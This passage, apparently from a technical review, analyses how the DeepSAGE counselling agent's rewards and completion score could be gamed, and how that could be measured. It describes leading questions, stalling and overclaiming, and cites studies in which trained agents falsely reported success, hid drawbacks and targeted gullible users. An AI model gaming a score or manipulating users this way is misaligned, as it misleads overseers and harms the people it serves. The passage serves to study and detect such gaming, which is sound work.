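The original model also had a lot of room for improvement. It had learned from the introductory sentences of BBC articles, which often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and people judged only 24% of those sentences to be supported. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the entailment model already classified 94% as supported, the same kind of training added only 5 points. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference summary, fell from 45.3 to 41.8 while the human ratings rose, partly because dropping an unsupported claim makes a summary less like a reference that contains it.

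This success doesn't transfer directly to stage completion because the roles of the two texts are reversed. A summarising model writes the hypothesis, so the safest way to raise entailment is to claim less. In DeepSAGE the client's reply is the premise, so claiming more raises the entailment probability. "I agree to everything you've suggested" entails the homework goal more strongly than "I could probably manage the walk", even if the second client is more likely to do any homework. The checks for short and copied summaries would therefore miss overclaiming, the most likely problem in a stage check.

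### Entailment rewards in dialogue

In the dialogue experiment, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, trained a chat agent to stay in character. The agent gets a persona of four or five sentences, such as "My cat's name is Tom", and must answer messages without contradicting them. Its reward has two parts:

$$R = \lambda\, p(\text{human}) + (1-\lambda)\left(\max_i E_i - \max_j C_j\right)$$

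The first part is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the reply. In the second, $E_i$ and $C_j$ are the probabilities that the reply entails or contradicts each persona sentence. Unlike DeepSAGE's reward, this one scores a contradiction lower than a neutral reply. Song and colleagues trained the entailment model on Welleck and colleagues' dialogue corpus, which contains many pairs of replies and persona sentences.

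They report that their agent beat strong alternatives in both human and automatic evaluation, especially on consistency with the persona. They sensibly used a different entailment model for the automatic evaluation than for the reward, so an agent that had learned to exploit one model's mistakes would get less credit for it.

But the reward doesn't match the paper's own definition of consistency, which counts a reply unrelated to the persona as consistent because it contradicts nothing. The entailment part of the reward gives such a reply about zero. If someone complains about the cost of parking, "That's awful, where do you live?" is a good answer but scores almost nothing on this part, while "I have a cat named Tom" could score nearly the maximum.

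The first part of the reward wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because its classifier also ignores the partner's message. Song and colleagues tried including the message but left it out when the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. A natural sentence about Tom could therefore get a high reward in answer to any question. Additional training on human replies, which do depend on the message, probably kept the agent on the subject. Song and colleagues alternated this with the reward training because training on the reward alone was unstable.

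A better consistency rating could therefore mean that the agent contradicts its persona less or that it mentions its persona more. Counting how often its replies repeat the persona's facts, and how often the partner had asked about them, would help show which is happening. DeepSAGE's completion score has a similar gap because it leaves out the counsellor's question.

### Why the results differed

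Rewards that compared embeddings had the worst results in these experiments. Schmidt and Hofmann's combined reward produced more fluent sentences than BLEU alone, but models learned nothing useful from BERTScore, and rewarding similarity to reference programs didn't increase correct answers. The clearer gains came from entailment and from matching individual points. However, six experiments on different tasks aren't enough to rank the methods, and researchers are more likely to publish a new reward when it works. Roit, Song and Wang, each with colleagues, were presenting their own methods, whereas Zhao and colleagues tried BERTScore only as an alternative to the rewards they preferred.

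Having a detailed text to compare with also helped. Roit and colleagues had the whole article, and Wang and colleagues had a person's critique of the same two answers. When GPT-5 mini judged whether a critique from a judge was correct, it agreed with the hand labels on 42 of 49 examples if it could match the main points against the human critique, but on only 24 if it couldn't. A short, general stage goal provides much less to match. But a detailed reference wasn't enough, since Zhao and colleagues had the original text and Mellgren and colleagues had a full program for every problem.

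The studies also differed in whether similarity could make up for failing at the task. Wang and colleagues gave a judge no reward for a wrong verdict, however closely its critique resembled the human one. When they also rewarded similarity after wrong verdicts, the benchmark average fell from 0.648 to 0.628. Mellgren and colleagues added the rewards together, so similarity could outweigh a wrong answer. DeepSAGE's gate limits this by requiring at least 0.6 on each part. Using the same average as a reward would remove those minimums, and raising similarity by 0.1 would earn as much as raising entailment by 0.1.

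The problem with the F1 reward appeared only late in training, so a shorter experiment would have shown only the improvement. Wang and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a separate model to predict the similarity reward for comparisons without a human critique. The predictor gradually became less accurate as the judge's writing changed, but it stayed accurate if they kept updating it. DeepSAGE's embedding and entailment models don't change, so if an agent trained on their scores for long enough, their accuracy at the start could be a poor guide to their accuracy at the end.

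## Can an agent raise the score through its own words or its partner's?

DeepSAGE's policy isn't trained on the completion score. Zhang and colleagues give it a separate reward after each exchange:

$$R = \alpha\,Rel + (1-\alpha)\,D - \lambda T$$

$Rel$ is the relevance of the counsellor's reply, $D$ measures how much the client discloses about themselves, and $T$ is the number of turns so far in the stage. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5. The penalty $\lambda$ is 0.001 in the paper's main text but 0.01 in its appendix.

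Relevance is the sum of two entailment probabilities:

$$Rel = P(\text{client's words entail counsellor's reply}) + P(\text{counsellor's reply entails stage goal})$$

The first term is meant to keep the counsellor's reply connected to what the client has said, and the second to keep it moving towards the goal. Their sum, the relevance score, can reach 2, while the self-disclosure score can't exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues don't mention rescaling either score, so with equal weights of 0.5, relevance can contribute up to 1 point and self-disclosure only 0.5.

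The reward thus depends heavily on the counsellor's words, so an agent could raise it by talking differently. To raise the completion score, which depends only on the client's words, the agent has to get the client to talk differently.

### The counsellor's own words

The second relevance term is high when the counsellor's reply implies that the client has met the goal, whether or not that is true. For example, "You've told me your mood, and that's everything" entails most of the mood-check goal even if the client has said nothing about mood. The first term rewards replies that follow from the client's words, and the safest way to produce one is to repeat those words.

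Suppose a client has just said "I don't know how I feel". The table shows the rough scores an ideal entailment model would give three invented replies.

| Counsellor's reply | Follows from the client's words | Entails the goal | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You aren't sure how you feel." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "You've told me your mood, and that's everything." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "What number from 1 to 10 comes closest?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

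The third reply is the only one likely to get a mood rating, but it scores lowest because it is a question, which asserts nothing and so strictly entails nothing. The actual entailment model would give less extreme scores, and its scores for questions are hard to predict.

A reply could in principle score high on both terms, but an accurate gate would make this rare. If the client's words entail the counsellor's reply, and the reply entails the goal, then the client's words entail the goal too. The stage should already have ended, and DeepSAGE would be comparing the reply with the next stage's goal. So a counsellor who says the client has met the current goal is usually speaking too early, unless the gate has missed a good answer.

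Counsellors restate a client's words to show that they have listened and to check that they have understood, so restatement isn't gaming in itself. Six mental-health experts reviewed 18 DeepSAGE conversations, and their comments included praise for validation that reused the client's own language. Restatement would become gaming if it replaced the questions that move a session forward.

The published conversations show no sign of that. All eleven of the counsellor's printed replies contain a question, and the experts complained that some conversations relied too much on questions. But the policy had little opportunity to learn anything else, because it chooses only the intention, and the prompt for each of the seven intentions includes an example reply that asks a question.

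Focus is probably the intention closest to stating the goal. It steers the client back to the stage goal with explicit cues, such as "Let's return to your mood rating—what is it now?" Random choice would select Focus one time in seven. With anxious clients, the trained policy chose it more often than that in ten of the eleven stages, and with depressed clients it did so in about half of them. The second relevance term might have encouraged this slight preference, but Focus is also a sensible choice with an anxious client who keeps drifting off the subject.

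### When the agent chooses its own stage

An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StagePilot*, give their agent much more direct control over its reward. StagePilot simulates how predators groom teenagers online, for use in prevention education. At each step, its policy selects one of six stages, and a language model writes a message to suit. The reward is

$$R = \alpha\,r_{\text{sent}} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{5}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

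where $r_{\text{sent}}$ estimates how positive the partner's response is, and $s$ is the stage the agent has just selected. The second part rises from 0 at stage 1 to 1 at stage 6.

Selecting a higher stage therefore raises this part of the reward immediately, whatever the partner does. With equal weights, for example, moving up one stage adds 0.1, which outweighs any drop in sentiment smaller than 0.2. The agent can move only to a neighbouring stage, but the reward doesn't require the partner to have reached a goal before the agent moves up.

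The sentiment part can also give bland responses a high score. An and colleagues use a classifier with negative, neutral and positive classes, but drop the neutral class before computing the probability. Suppose the classifier's raw outputs are −2 for negative, 5 for neutral and 0 for positive. With all three classes, softmax makes the response 99% neutral. Without the neutral class, it makes the response 88% positive, so a noncommittal "ok" could score nearly as high as real enthusiasm.

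This design is easier to defend for simulating a manipulative person than for counselling, because the simulated predator is supposed to decide when to escalate. A counselling agent with the same reward could earn more by moving on from the mood check without learning the client's mood. DeepSAGE avoids this because its policy doesn't choose the stage.

### Self-disclosure and the length of a stage

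DeepSAGE measures self-disclosure by counting first-person pronouns and mentions of personal subjects such as family, work and past experiences. The pronoun count has little to do with whether a reply meets the stage goal. In the mood check, "Four" meets the goal with no first-person pronouns, while "I don't know how I feel" contains two and doesn't meet it.

The same problem occurs in longer replies. The client's story about rushing a paper, a good answer with real disclosure, has eight first-person pronouns. The client's reply doubting that they will do the homework has six. "I guess", "I think" and "I'm not sure" all add to the count, so the counsellor can score higher with a hesitant client than with a direct one. Doubts can be worth hearing in therapy, but a pronoun count doesn't measure whether the client has said anything useful.

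The agent also receives the reward after every exchange, which can make it worthwhile to prolong a stage. Suppose relevance is 0.8 and self-disclosure is 0.6. With equal weights, the reward is 0.70 before any penalty. By the tenth turn of a stage, the larger of the two published penalties subtracts 0.10, leaving 0.60, while the smaller would leave 0.69. Even the larger penalty wouldn't cancel the reward until the seventieth turn, and no stage can last more than ten turns.

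The effect adds up over a session. At two turns per exchange, a counsellor who completed every stage in one exchange would finish after 11 exchanges, while one who used every stage's full limit would take 36. If each exchange earned 0.70 before the larger penalty, rewards would total about 7.5 for the quick session and 23.4 for the slow one. DeepSAGE discounts later rewards by only 1% per step, far too little to close the gap.

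But sessions were shorter under the trained policy than when DeepSAGE chose intentions at random. They averaged 46.10 counsellor utterances compared with 50.85 for anxious clients, and 47.60 compared with 51.20 for depressed clients. If the policy was learning to collect reward by stalling, the effect was too weak to show in session length.

The limit of 60 utterances on training conversations may explain why, but the paper doesn't specify whether it includes the client's utterances. If it does, it allows only 30 exchanges, and most conversations would have ended before the last stage. Staying in a stage then wouldn't have lengthened the conversation. It would only have increased the penalty, which resets to zero in each new stage, so training would have favoured moving on. If the limit counts only the counsellor's utterances, an average session would fit within it, and stalling could still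 increase the total reward.

A developer who raised or removed the limit in order to train on complete sessions could therefore create an incentive that the original training didn't have, without changing the reward formula.

### How the goal's wording can reach the client

The completion score is not based on the counsellor's words, but they can affect it through the client's reply. DeepSAGE puts the stage goal in the counsellor model's prompt and asks for a reply that advances the stage. The prompt forbids the counsellor from naming the selected intention but does not forbid it from revealing the goal.

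In the homework stage, the goal is "Client agrees to all homework". The counsellor could ask, "So do you agree to all the homework?" and the client might answer, "Yes, I agree to all the homework." DeepSAGE then compares that answer with the goal, and the two have nearly the same wording. The comparison doesn't include the question, so it can't detect that the counsellor supplied that wording.

A more open question could get a better answer but a lower score. If the counsellor asks "What would you be willing to try this week?", the client might say "I could text Sam tonight." That reply contains a plan but shares no important words with the goal. A developer who compared counsellor prompts by their completion scores could therefore choose one that makes the counsellor ask leading questions.

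Leading questions don't always raise the score, because a client who answers only "Yes" repeats none of the goal's wording and may score low on similarity. However, the simulated clients usually seem to give longer answers, and none of the eleven printed replies is just "Yes" or "No".

The client model can't copy the goal from its instructions, because they leave out the goal sentence. They also tell it not to state the goal. But its input includes the counsellor's latest reply, and if that reply contains the goal's wording, the client model can't reliably recognise it. The instruction probably does more to stop the client from volunteering the goal than to stop it from repeating a question that contains it.

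None of the counsellor's printed replies quotes a stage goal, so this path is possible but hasn't been observed. The trained policy did raise the completion score, which averaged 0.85 with anxious clients, compared with 0.77 for random intentions. Since that score wasn't part of the reward, the improvement must have come indirectly. The policy may have learned to time its questions better. The second relevance term rewards the counsellor's wording for being closer to the goal, so the policy may also have favoured intentions that produce such wording, and clients may then have adopted it.

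Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSAGE with five values of $\alpha$, the reward weight that sets how much relevance counts compared with self-disclosure, and the results fit both explanations.

| Weight on relevance | Average completion score | Turns per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 114.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 108.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 102.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 101.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 94.71 |

As relevance counted for more, sessions became shorter and scores rose slightly. A counsellor who keeps clients on topic could explain this pattern, but so could one who prompts them to say words that raise the score. The score differences are small, and some may be due to chance, but session length fell steadily and by a fairly large amount.

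Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording who first used each of the goal's important words in a stage. If clients rarely used "agree" and "homework" unless the counsellor had used them first, the higher scores would be weaker evidence of what the clients had decided.

### Why simulated clients may agree too easily

A simulated client has little reason to refuse. A real client who agrees to homework has to find time for it and may have to admit next week that they didn't do it, but a simulated client never has to do it because the simulation ends with the session. Language models trained as assistants also learn to be helpful, which prepares them poorly to play someone who resists help.

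Zhang and colleagues anticipated some of this, and the clients in their printed examples do sound as hesitant as instructed. But in all eleven replies, the client answers at least part of the counsellor's question. None of them refuses, changes the subject or objects to being asked. Zhang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the stages, so they may have left out less cooperative replies. They also asked the experts whether the conversations seemed too agreeable or too conveniently resolved, among other faults, but report no figure for that question.

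Simulated users can abandon the goals they were given. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied simulated customers told to book travel or return purchases. In one example, a customer accepts a refund in store credit against their instructions. Across five language models and three sets of tasks, the simulated customers failed on roughly 10% to 40% of the items in their instructions.

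The models were much worse at following rules about how to behave, such as "you are a private person and reveal little about yourself", than at pursuing their tasks. On the retail tasks, they completed or properly attempted at least 96% of their main objectives but followed only 37% to 46% of these rules. This matters for DeepSAGE because "be hesitant" and "don't state the goal" are rules of this kind.

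The low figures partly reflect strict scoring, since a single lapse in a conversation counted as a failure. The automatic judge also agreed with human annotators on only 73% of these rules. Mehri and colleagues didn't test DeepSAGE's client model, GPT-4o mini, as a simulated customer, and newer models may do better. But the result is a good reason to check whether simulated clients follow their instructions.

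Making clients difficult through instructions alone may not be enough either. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to simulate customers who were impatient, wandered off the subject, sent incomplete messages or asked for services that didn't exist. One described the behaviour in the prompt, while the other used extra language-model components to produce it at suitable moments.

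On one set of booking tasks, the agent succeeded with about 93% of cooperative customers under either method. When customers combined two kinds of awkward behaviour, its success rate averaged 88% with the prompt-only method and 81% with the extra components. DeepSAGE uses the prompt-only method for its clients, so they may be easier to deal with than their instructions suggest.

Shim and colleagues also found that a small model trained only on successful conversations with cooperative customers reached 92% with such customers but 61% with those who asked for unavailable services. Adding awkward customers to the training data raised the second figure to 86% without lowering the first. These were booking agents that learned by imitation, so the size of the gap may not carry over to counselling. But a counsellor trained on clients who accept its suggestions similarly gets little practice with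 those who don't.

Compliant simulated clients also make gaming easier to learn. If they repeat the goal after 60% of leading questions and real clients would do so after 10%, leading questions will look six times as effective in training as they are with real clients. The agent would then score lower with real people, but it might keep asking the same leading questions.

### Learning to influence the partner

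The clearest evidence that agents can learn to exploit their partners comes from training on approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Two of their four kinds of conversation correspond closely to the two routes in this section.

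In the first, a user asks the agent to book something, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking. A counsellor that says "You've agreed to all the homework" when the client hasn't would be making the same kind of false claim.

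In the second, a user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking for the first time. The simulation gave users who went ahead a good experience, which could improve their later ratings of the agent. The agent learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The agent raised its reward by changing what its partner did. More generally, a policy trained against a dialogue model can learn to steer that model towards a target reply.

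Williams and colleagues concede that the second set-up is unrealistic, and they chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded, so their experiments don't show how often it would arise elsewhere. The model started out behaving well in almost every case, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

In a therapy-like setting, users whose background descriptions implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging their harmful wishes. Even when these users made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage those wishes, while behaving normally with most other users.

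A completion score could hide a similar pattern. Suppose 2 clients in 100 repeat whatever a leading question suggests, and the agent starts asking them leading questions while treating everyone else as before. Their scores rise from 0.50 to 0.95, but the average rises by only 0.009. Anyone watching the average would miss the change, even though those two clients would be leaving every stage without having met its goal.

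DeepSAGE's policy receives an embedding of the last few utterances, which contains some information about how compliant a client sounds, but the policy can do little with that information because it has only seven intentions to choose from.

A reward based on the partner's replies doesn't have to encourage this. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained agents acting as a teacher and a fitness adviser to find out what kind of person they were talking to. Each simulated user had a hidden type, such as a preferred way of learning. Besides the usual reward for a good conversation, the agent earned a bonus when an exchange improved its prediction of that type. These agents learned more about their users than agents without the bonus, and adapted to them better.

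The bonus is a form of potential-based reward shaping. It rewards improvement, so the agent earns almost nothing by repeating a question. If the probability the agent assigns to the correct type rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the bonus might be 0.3. If the next exchange leaves the probability at 0.7, the bonus is about zero. DeepSAGE's counsellor, by contrast, can earn the same reward for relevance and self-disclosure after every exchange.

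The bonus also depends on the student's hidden type, which the conversation can't change. Suppose the teacher asks "You learn best from stories, don't you?" and a compliant student who prefers practical exercises says yes. If the teacher believes the answer, its prediction gets worse and it loses reward, whereas a bonus for confidence alone would have rewarded the false yes. This protection depends on the simulated student usually acting according to type, which the work on simulated customers gives some reason to doubt. Wan and colleagues can at least compare the teacher's prediction with the type they assigned. DeepSAGE's completion score isn't checked against any such fact, so a client who says yes just to please the counsellor can score as high as one who means it.

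## Can a success rate be trusted when the same score produces it?

DeepSAGE's main evidence that its sessions reach their goals is the session success rate. Zhang and colleagues compute it by averaging the completion scores of the client's last reply in each of the eleven stages. The name is a little misleading, because the figure isn't the share of sessions or stages that succeeded. A session whose stages all ended on a score of 0.79 would have a success rate of 0.79, even though no reply reached the 0.8 threshold.

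DeepSAGE and three other systems in the paper follow the stages. Stage-Prompt uses DeepSAGE's gate and tells a language model the current stage and its goal, but has no policy for choosing intentions. The random version keeps everything in DeepSAGE except the learned policy. Full-Protocol gives a language model all eleven stages and goals at once and lets it decide when to move on.

| System | What ends a stage | Success rate, anxious clients | Success rate, depressed clients | Counsellor utterances (anxious, depressed) |
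|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSAGE | Gate or turn limit | 0.8494 | 0.8400 | 46.10, 47.60 |
| Stage-Prompt | Gate or turn limit | 0.7821 | 0.7652 | 64.50, 66.00 |
| Random intentions | Gate or turn limit | 0.7657 | 0.7733 | 50.85, 51.20 |
| Full-Protocol | The language model | 0.4792 | 0.3834 | 50.00, 50.00 |

To test these differences, Zhang and colleagues matched sessions by run number and simulated client, then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences between matched sessions by size and checks whether the larger ones tend to favour one system. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this one-sided if the two systems didn't differ. The p-values below are Holm-corrected, which raises them to allow for several comparisons.

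| DeepSAGE compared with | Median lead, anxious | p | Median lead, depressed | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random intentions | 0.088 | 0.00005 | 0.066 | 0.000008 |
| Stage-Prompt | 0.078 | 0.00005 | 0.052 | 0.0056 |
| Full-Protocol | 0.396 | 0.000006 | 0.366 | 0.000006 |

The tests seem to have used 20 pairs of sessions, although the averages come from 100 sessions. If one system wins all 20 pairs, the uncorrected p-value is $2/2^{20}$, or 0.0000019, which is the published value for Full-Protocol. Twenty pairs are enough here because nearly all the differences have the same sign.

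Chance is an unlikely explanation for DeepSAGE's lead, but the significance tests don't check whether the scores are accurate. If DeepSAGE's clients echoed the goals more often and the score overrated echoes, the p-values could be just as small. The paper also reports only one random seed for training, so the tests can't show whether a second trained policy would do as well.

### The gate decides what the metric records

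When a completion score of 0.8 or more ends a stage and the success rate records that same score, the success rate repeats the score's errors and so can't reveal them. An echo that passes the mood check at 0.9 counts as a 0.9, even though the client never gave a rating. A stage in which a good answer scored 0.5 looks like a failure if nothing the client says later scores higher.

The shared score also pushes the average up, since every stage that passes the gate scores at least 0.8 whatever the client said. Suppose the completion score were random, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a gate, the last reply in each stage would score 0.50 on average. With a gate and up to five replies per stage, 67% of stages would score at least 0.8. Those stages would average 0.90 and the rest 0.40, for a success rate of 0.74.

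DeepSAGE's score carries some information, but the example shows that a stopping rule can create a gap of 0.24 between two systems whose clients do equally well. The actual gap between Stage-Prompt and Full-Protocol with anxious clients is 0.30, so the stopping rule could account for much of it.

Full-Protocol is also at a disadvantage if its counsellor asks a follow-up question after the client rates their mood as a 4. The client's last reply in the stage might then be "Yeah, that's probably why", which contains no rating. DeepSAGE's gate could have ended the stage at the 4 and recorded the reply containing that rating.

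Full-Protocol's sessions averaged exactly 50 counsellor utterances, the maximum, so every session must have reached the limit, and some may have ended before the last stage. The formula divides by eleven, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they score a stage that a session never reached. If unreached stages count as zero, a session that averaged 0.80 over seven stages and missed the other four would have a success rate of 0.51. Full-Protocol may well be a worse counsellor too, since it has to keep track of eleven goals by itself, but its success rate doesn't show how much worse.

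The comparison with random intentions is fairer because both systems have the same gate, turn limits and prompts. DeepSAGE leads by 0.08 with anxious clients and 0.07 with depressed ones, which could mean a meaningful difference in stages passed. If passing replies averaged 0.88 and the others 0.45 (both figures invented), DeepSAGE would pass 93% of stages with anxious clients and the random version 73%, a difference of about two stages per session. The paper doesn't report the actual percentages of stages passed in this experiment.

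DeepSAGE's success rate is also about 0.17 above its average score in the threshold test at the same settings. That unexplained gap is about twice DeepSAGE's lead over random intentions, so the exact size of the lead isn't very reliable.

Self-disclosure has a related problem because it is both part of the training reward and one of the reported results. With anxious clients, it was 0.65 for DeepSAGE, 0.61 for random intentions and 0.49 for Stage-Prompt. A policy rewarded for self-disclosure ought to produce more of it, so this result shows that training worked, not that clients became more open in a useful way. However, choosing intentions at random, without any training, gave about three-quarters of DeepSAGE's improvement over Stage-Prompt. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than training, probably the prompts for the seven intentions.

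### Disagreements within the paper

The main text describes DeepSAGE's lead over Stage-Prompt with depressed clients as borderline and non-significant, but the appendix gives a corrected p-value of 0.0056, well below the paper's cut-off of 0.05. The two also differ on the turn penalty and on how many recent utterances the policy reads (four or three), so someone repeating the experiment couldn't tell which settings produced the success rates.

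A larger disagreement concerns the length of the clients' replies. In the main results, replies to DeepSAGE were about 20% longer for anxious clients and 60% longer for depressed clients than replies to LLM4CBT, a prompted counsellor without stages. But in the paired tests, the median difference favours LLM4CBT with both kinds of client, and both results are significant after correction. With a lead of 60%, it is hard to believe that the average and the median favour different systems, although that can happen. The tests may have used different sessions or normalised length differently.

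The success rates are more consistent. For example, DeepSAGE's average lead over random intentions with anxious clients is 0.084 and its median lead is 0.088.

### What the experts rated

Six experts from fields such as clinical psychology, counselling and social work rated 18 randomly chosen DeepSAGE conversations. They rated overall realism, the counsellor's behaviour, the flow of the conversation, the plausibility of the client's emotions, the presence of recognisable counselling processes, and whether the conversation avoided seeming too polished or too neatly resolved.

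The experts judged that two-thirds of the conversations resembled real counselling, and they found the client's emotional changes plausible in 75% of valid judgements. They rated half of the conversations positively for counselling processes. But each expert read three conversations, so it seems that only one expert rated each of the 18 and that agreement between experts can't be measured. They also saw no conversations from the other systems, so the review can't show whether the learned policy beat random choice.

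None of the questions was about whether the client had met a stage goal. An expert could reasonably find a conversation realistic even if the client left the mood check without giving a rating, because real sessions are untidy too. Zhang and colleagues asked the experts about another automatic measure, the drop in the client's emotional intensity, and the experts judged it at least moderately appropriate as a sign of progress in 61.7% of their ratings. They report no similar question about the success rate.

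Zhang and colleagues advise readers to treat their gains mainly as "differences in model-scored proxies rather than as clinically validated outcomes". This is a sensible caution about whether the sessions would help patients. The success rate also needs a more basic check of whether the simulated clients met the stage goals.

### When people and judges disagree after training

Experiments with language-model judges suggest how far a score can move away from human opinion when researchers train agents on it.

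*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used role-played conversations in which each character has a private goal, such as persuading a friend to join a trip. GPT-4 read each whole conversation, which is more information than DeepSAGE's score is based on, and rated from 0 to 10 how well the characters achieved their goals. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate highly rated conversations, either between GPT-4 agents (behaviour cloning) or between copies of the model itself (self-reinforcement). GPT-4 and human raters then scored 28 conversations on hard tasks for each agent.

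| Agent | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained small model | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 agent | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

With both kinds of training, the small model improved by 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings and 1.40 in human ratings. GPT-4 rated it almost level with the GPT-4 agent, while people rated it about a point below that agent.

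Cloning, which produced most of the extra gap, copies GPT-4's style, so part of the explanation is probably that GPT-4 gives higher scores to its own style. But GPT-4 overrated its own agent by only 0.64, less than half as much as it overrated the fully trained model, so style is unlikely to explain everything. The sample is also small. On the human ratings, the fully trained model's improvement in goal completion narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059).

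*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained another small model in the same environment with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o rated it 7.81 and a model trained by the earlier method 6.84, while human raters gave them 5.89 and 5.41. The improvement also held across five judges and five conversation partners. Yu and colleagues concluded that their model hadn't gamed the reward.

The human ratings do show a real improvement, but it is only about half as large as the one in GPT-4o's ratings, and the gap between the two sets of ratings grew from 1.43 to 1.92. (If people rated only a sample of the conversations, the choice of sample could account for some of this.) GPT-4o's ratings also correlated more strongly with the human ratings for the new model, at 0.87 compared with 0.67. A judge can therefore rank one agent's conversations well and still overrate them, which matters for a success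 rate because readers rely on its absolute level.

Training can also raise a score while making the model worse. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. A judge rewarded it, up to 2 points, for matching the meaning of the real line and including all its information. The reward rose to about 1.4, or 1.8 when the model could reason before answering. Two annotators then compared each model's lines with the real ones without knowing which was which. The untrained model won 36.5% of these comparisons, and the judge-trained models won none.

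The trained models had become wordy and too accommodating. The judge was an untrained copy of the same small model, and a stronger one might have been less likely to reward such replies. Still, like a completion score, the reward compares a reply with a target text, and it rose even as the replies got worse.

DeepSAGE trained only the choice among seven intentions, and it used a different reward, so its score has probably moved less than these did. The problem is therefore likely to be smaller, but it would still need to be measured.

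### Why a second judge isn't enough

Rescoring the conversations with another model takes little work and can expose a bad score. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports that a judge from a different model family reversed the apparent advantage of all seven models in one comparison. For six of the seven, most of the advantage also disappeared when the original judge was not shown the models' written reasoning, so that judge had apparently been rewarding text that a user would never see.

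Agreement between judges is harder to interpret, because they may share biases. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that language models agreed with each other more than they agreed with people. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), which trained agents in the same role-playing environment, reports that three judges all preferred its method. The paper rightly calls the two additional judges supplementary evidence, since nobody had checked them against human ratings in that environment.

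Language-model judges also have trouble rating therapy and task-oriented dialogues. In *StoryMI* (2026), language models gave therapy dialogues uniformly high ratings, while human experts' ratings varied more and were notably lower on some qualities, such as naturalness. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people on 200 task-oriented conversations and found the judges substantially worse at telling better conversations from worse ones.

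### Checking the gate with human labels

A proper check would have people judge for each reply whether the client had met the stage goal. Comparing averages isn't enough, because a gate that passes ten bad replies and rejects ten good ones still has the right pass rate. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (2026) found average scores of 84.6 from a judge and 86.1 from people on the same 200 responses, but warns that similar averages don't establish agreement on individual items.

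The labellers should see the stage goal, the counsellor's question and the earlier part of the stage. They shouldn't see the completion score, the name of the system or anything after the reply, because the counsellor's next message could reveal that the stage had ended. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) used rating forms that showed the judge's scores next to the blank spaces for human ratings, and acknowledges that this probably inflated the agreement between them.

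*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) sets a better example. Three people rated 150 responses without knowing the judge's score, the model or the stage of training. The judge agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.79 versus 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than they did, so the paper uses its scores to track changes in harmfulness during training, not to measure absolute levels.

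For DeepSAGE, the sample should include replies that passed the gate, replies that ended a stage because the turns ran out, and replies after which the stage continued. Labels for the passing replies give precision, the share of passes that are real completions. Recall, the share of real completions that pass, also requires labels for the other replies.

Suppose 20% of 1,000 replies truly meet their goals. The gate passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest:

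| | Passes | Doesn't pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal met | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Goal not met | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The recall is 90%, but only 180 of the 260 passes are finished replies, so the precision is 69%. The gate is right on 90% of all replies, yet nearly a third of its passes are mistakes because unfinished replies outnumber finished ones four to one. The success rate would still record at least 0.8 for all 260.

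Precision also depends on how often clients meet the goal. With the same error rates, precision would be 90% in a stage where half the replies are complete and 32% in a stage where only 5% are. A builder should therefore report precision for each stage, since a combined figure could let good results in an easy greeting stage hide poor ones in the discussion of the diagnosis.

Labelling all 1,000 replies may cost too much, so people could label a sample of 100 passes and 100 other replies. They might find 69 real completions among the passes and 3 among the others. Dividing 69 by 72 would give a recall of 96%, which is too high because passes make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set. Weighting each group by its actual size gives about 89%. With 100 labelled passes, the precision would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so detecting small differences between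 systems would take more labels.

The labels should come from every system in the comparison, because training may change which replies pass. In the earlier example, 93% of stages pass with DeepSAGE and 73% with random intentions. If 69% of DeepSAGE's passes were real and 90% of the random version's were, the real pass rates would be about 64% with DeepSAGE and 66% with random intentions. The published success rates would still be 0.85 and 0.77.

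## Which changes make the score harder to game?

The simplest repair is to change the rule for combining similarity and entailment. The rule matters most when the two disagree, as they do for two invented replies in the homework stage. One is an echo with a similarity score of 1 and an entailment probability of 0.65. The other is a real completion in the client's own words, with a similarity score of 0.375 (a raw cosine of 0.45) and an entailment probability of 0.95. The threshold is 0.8.

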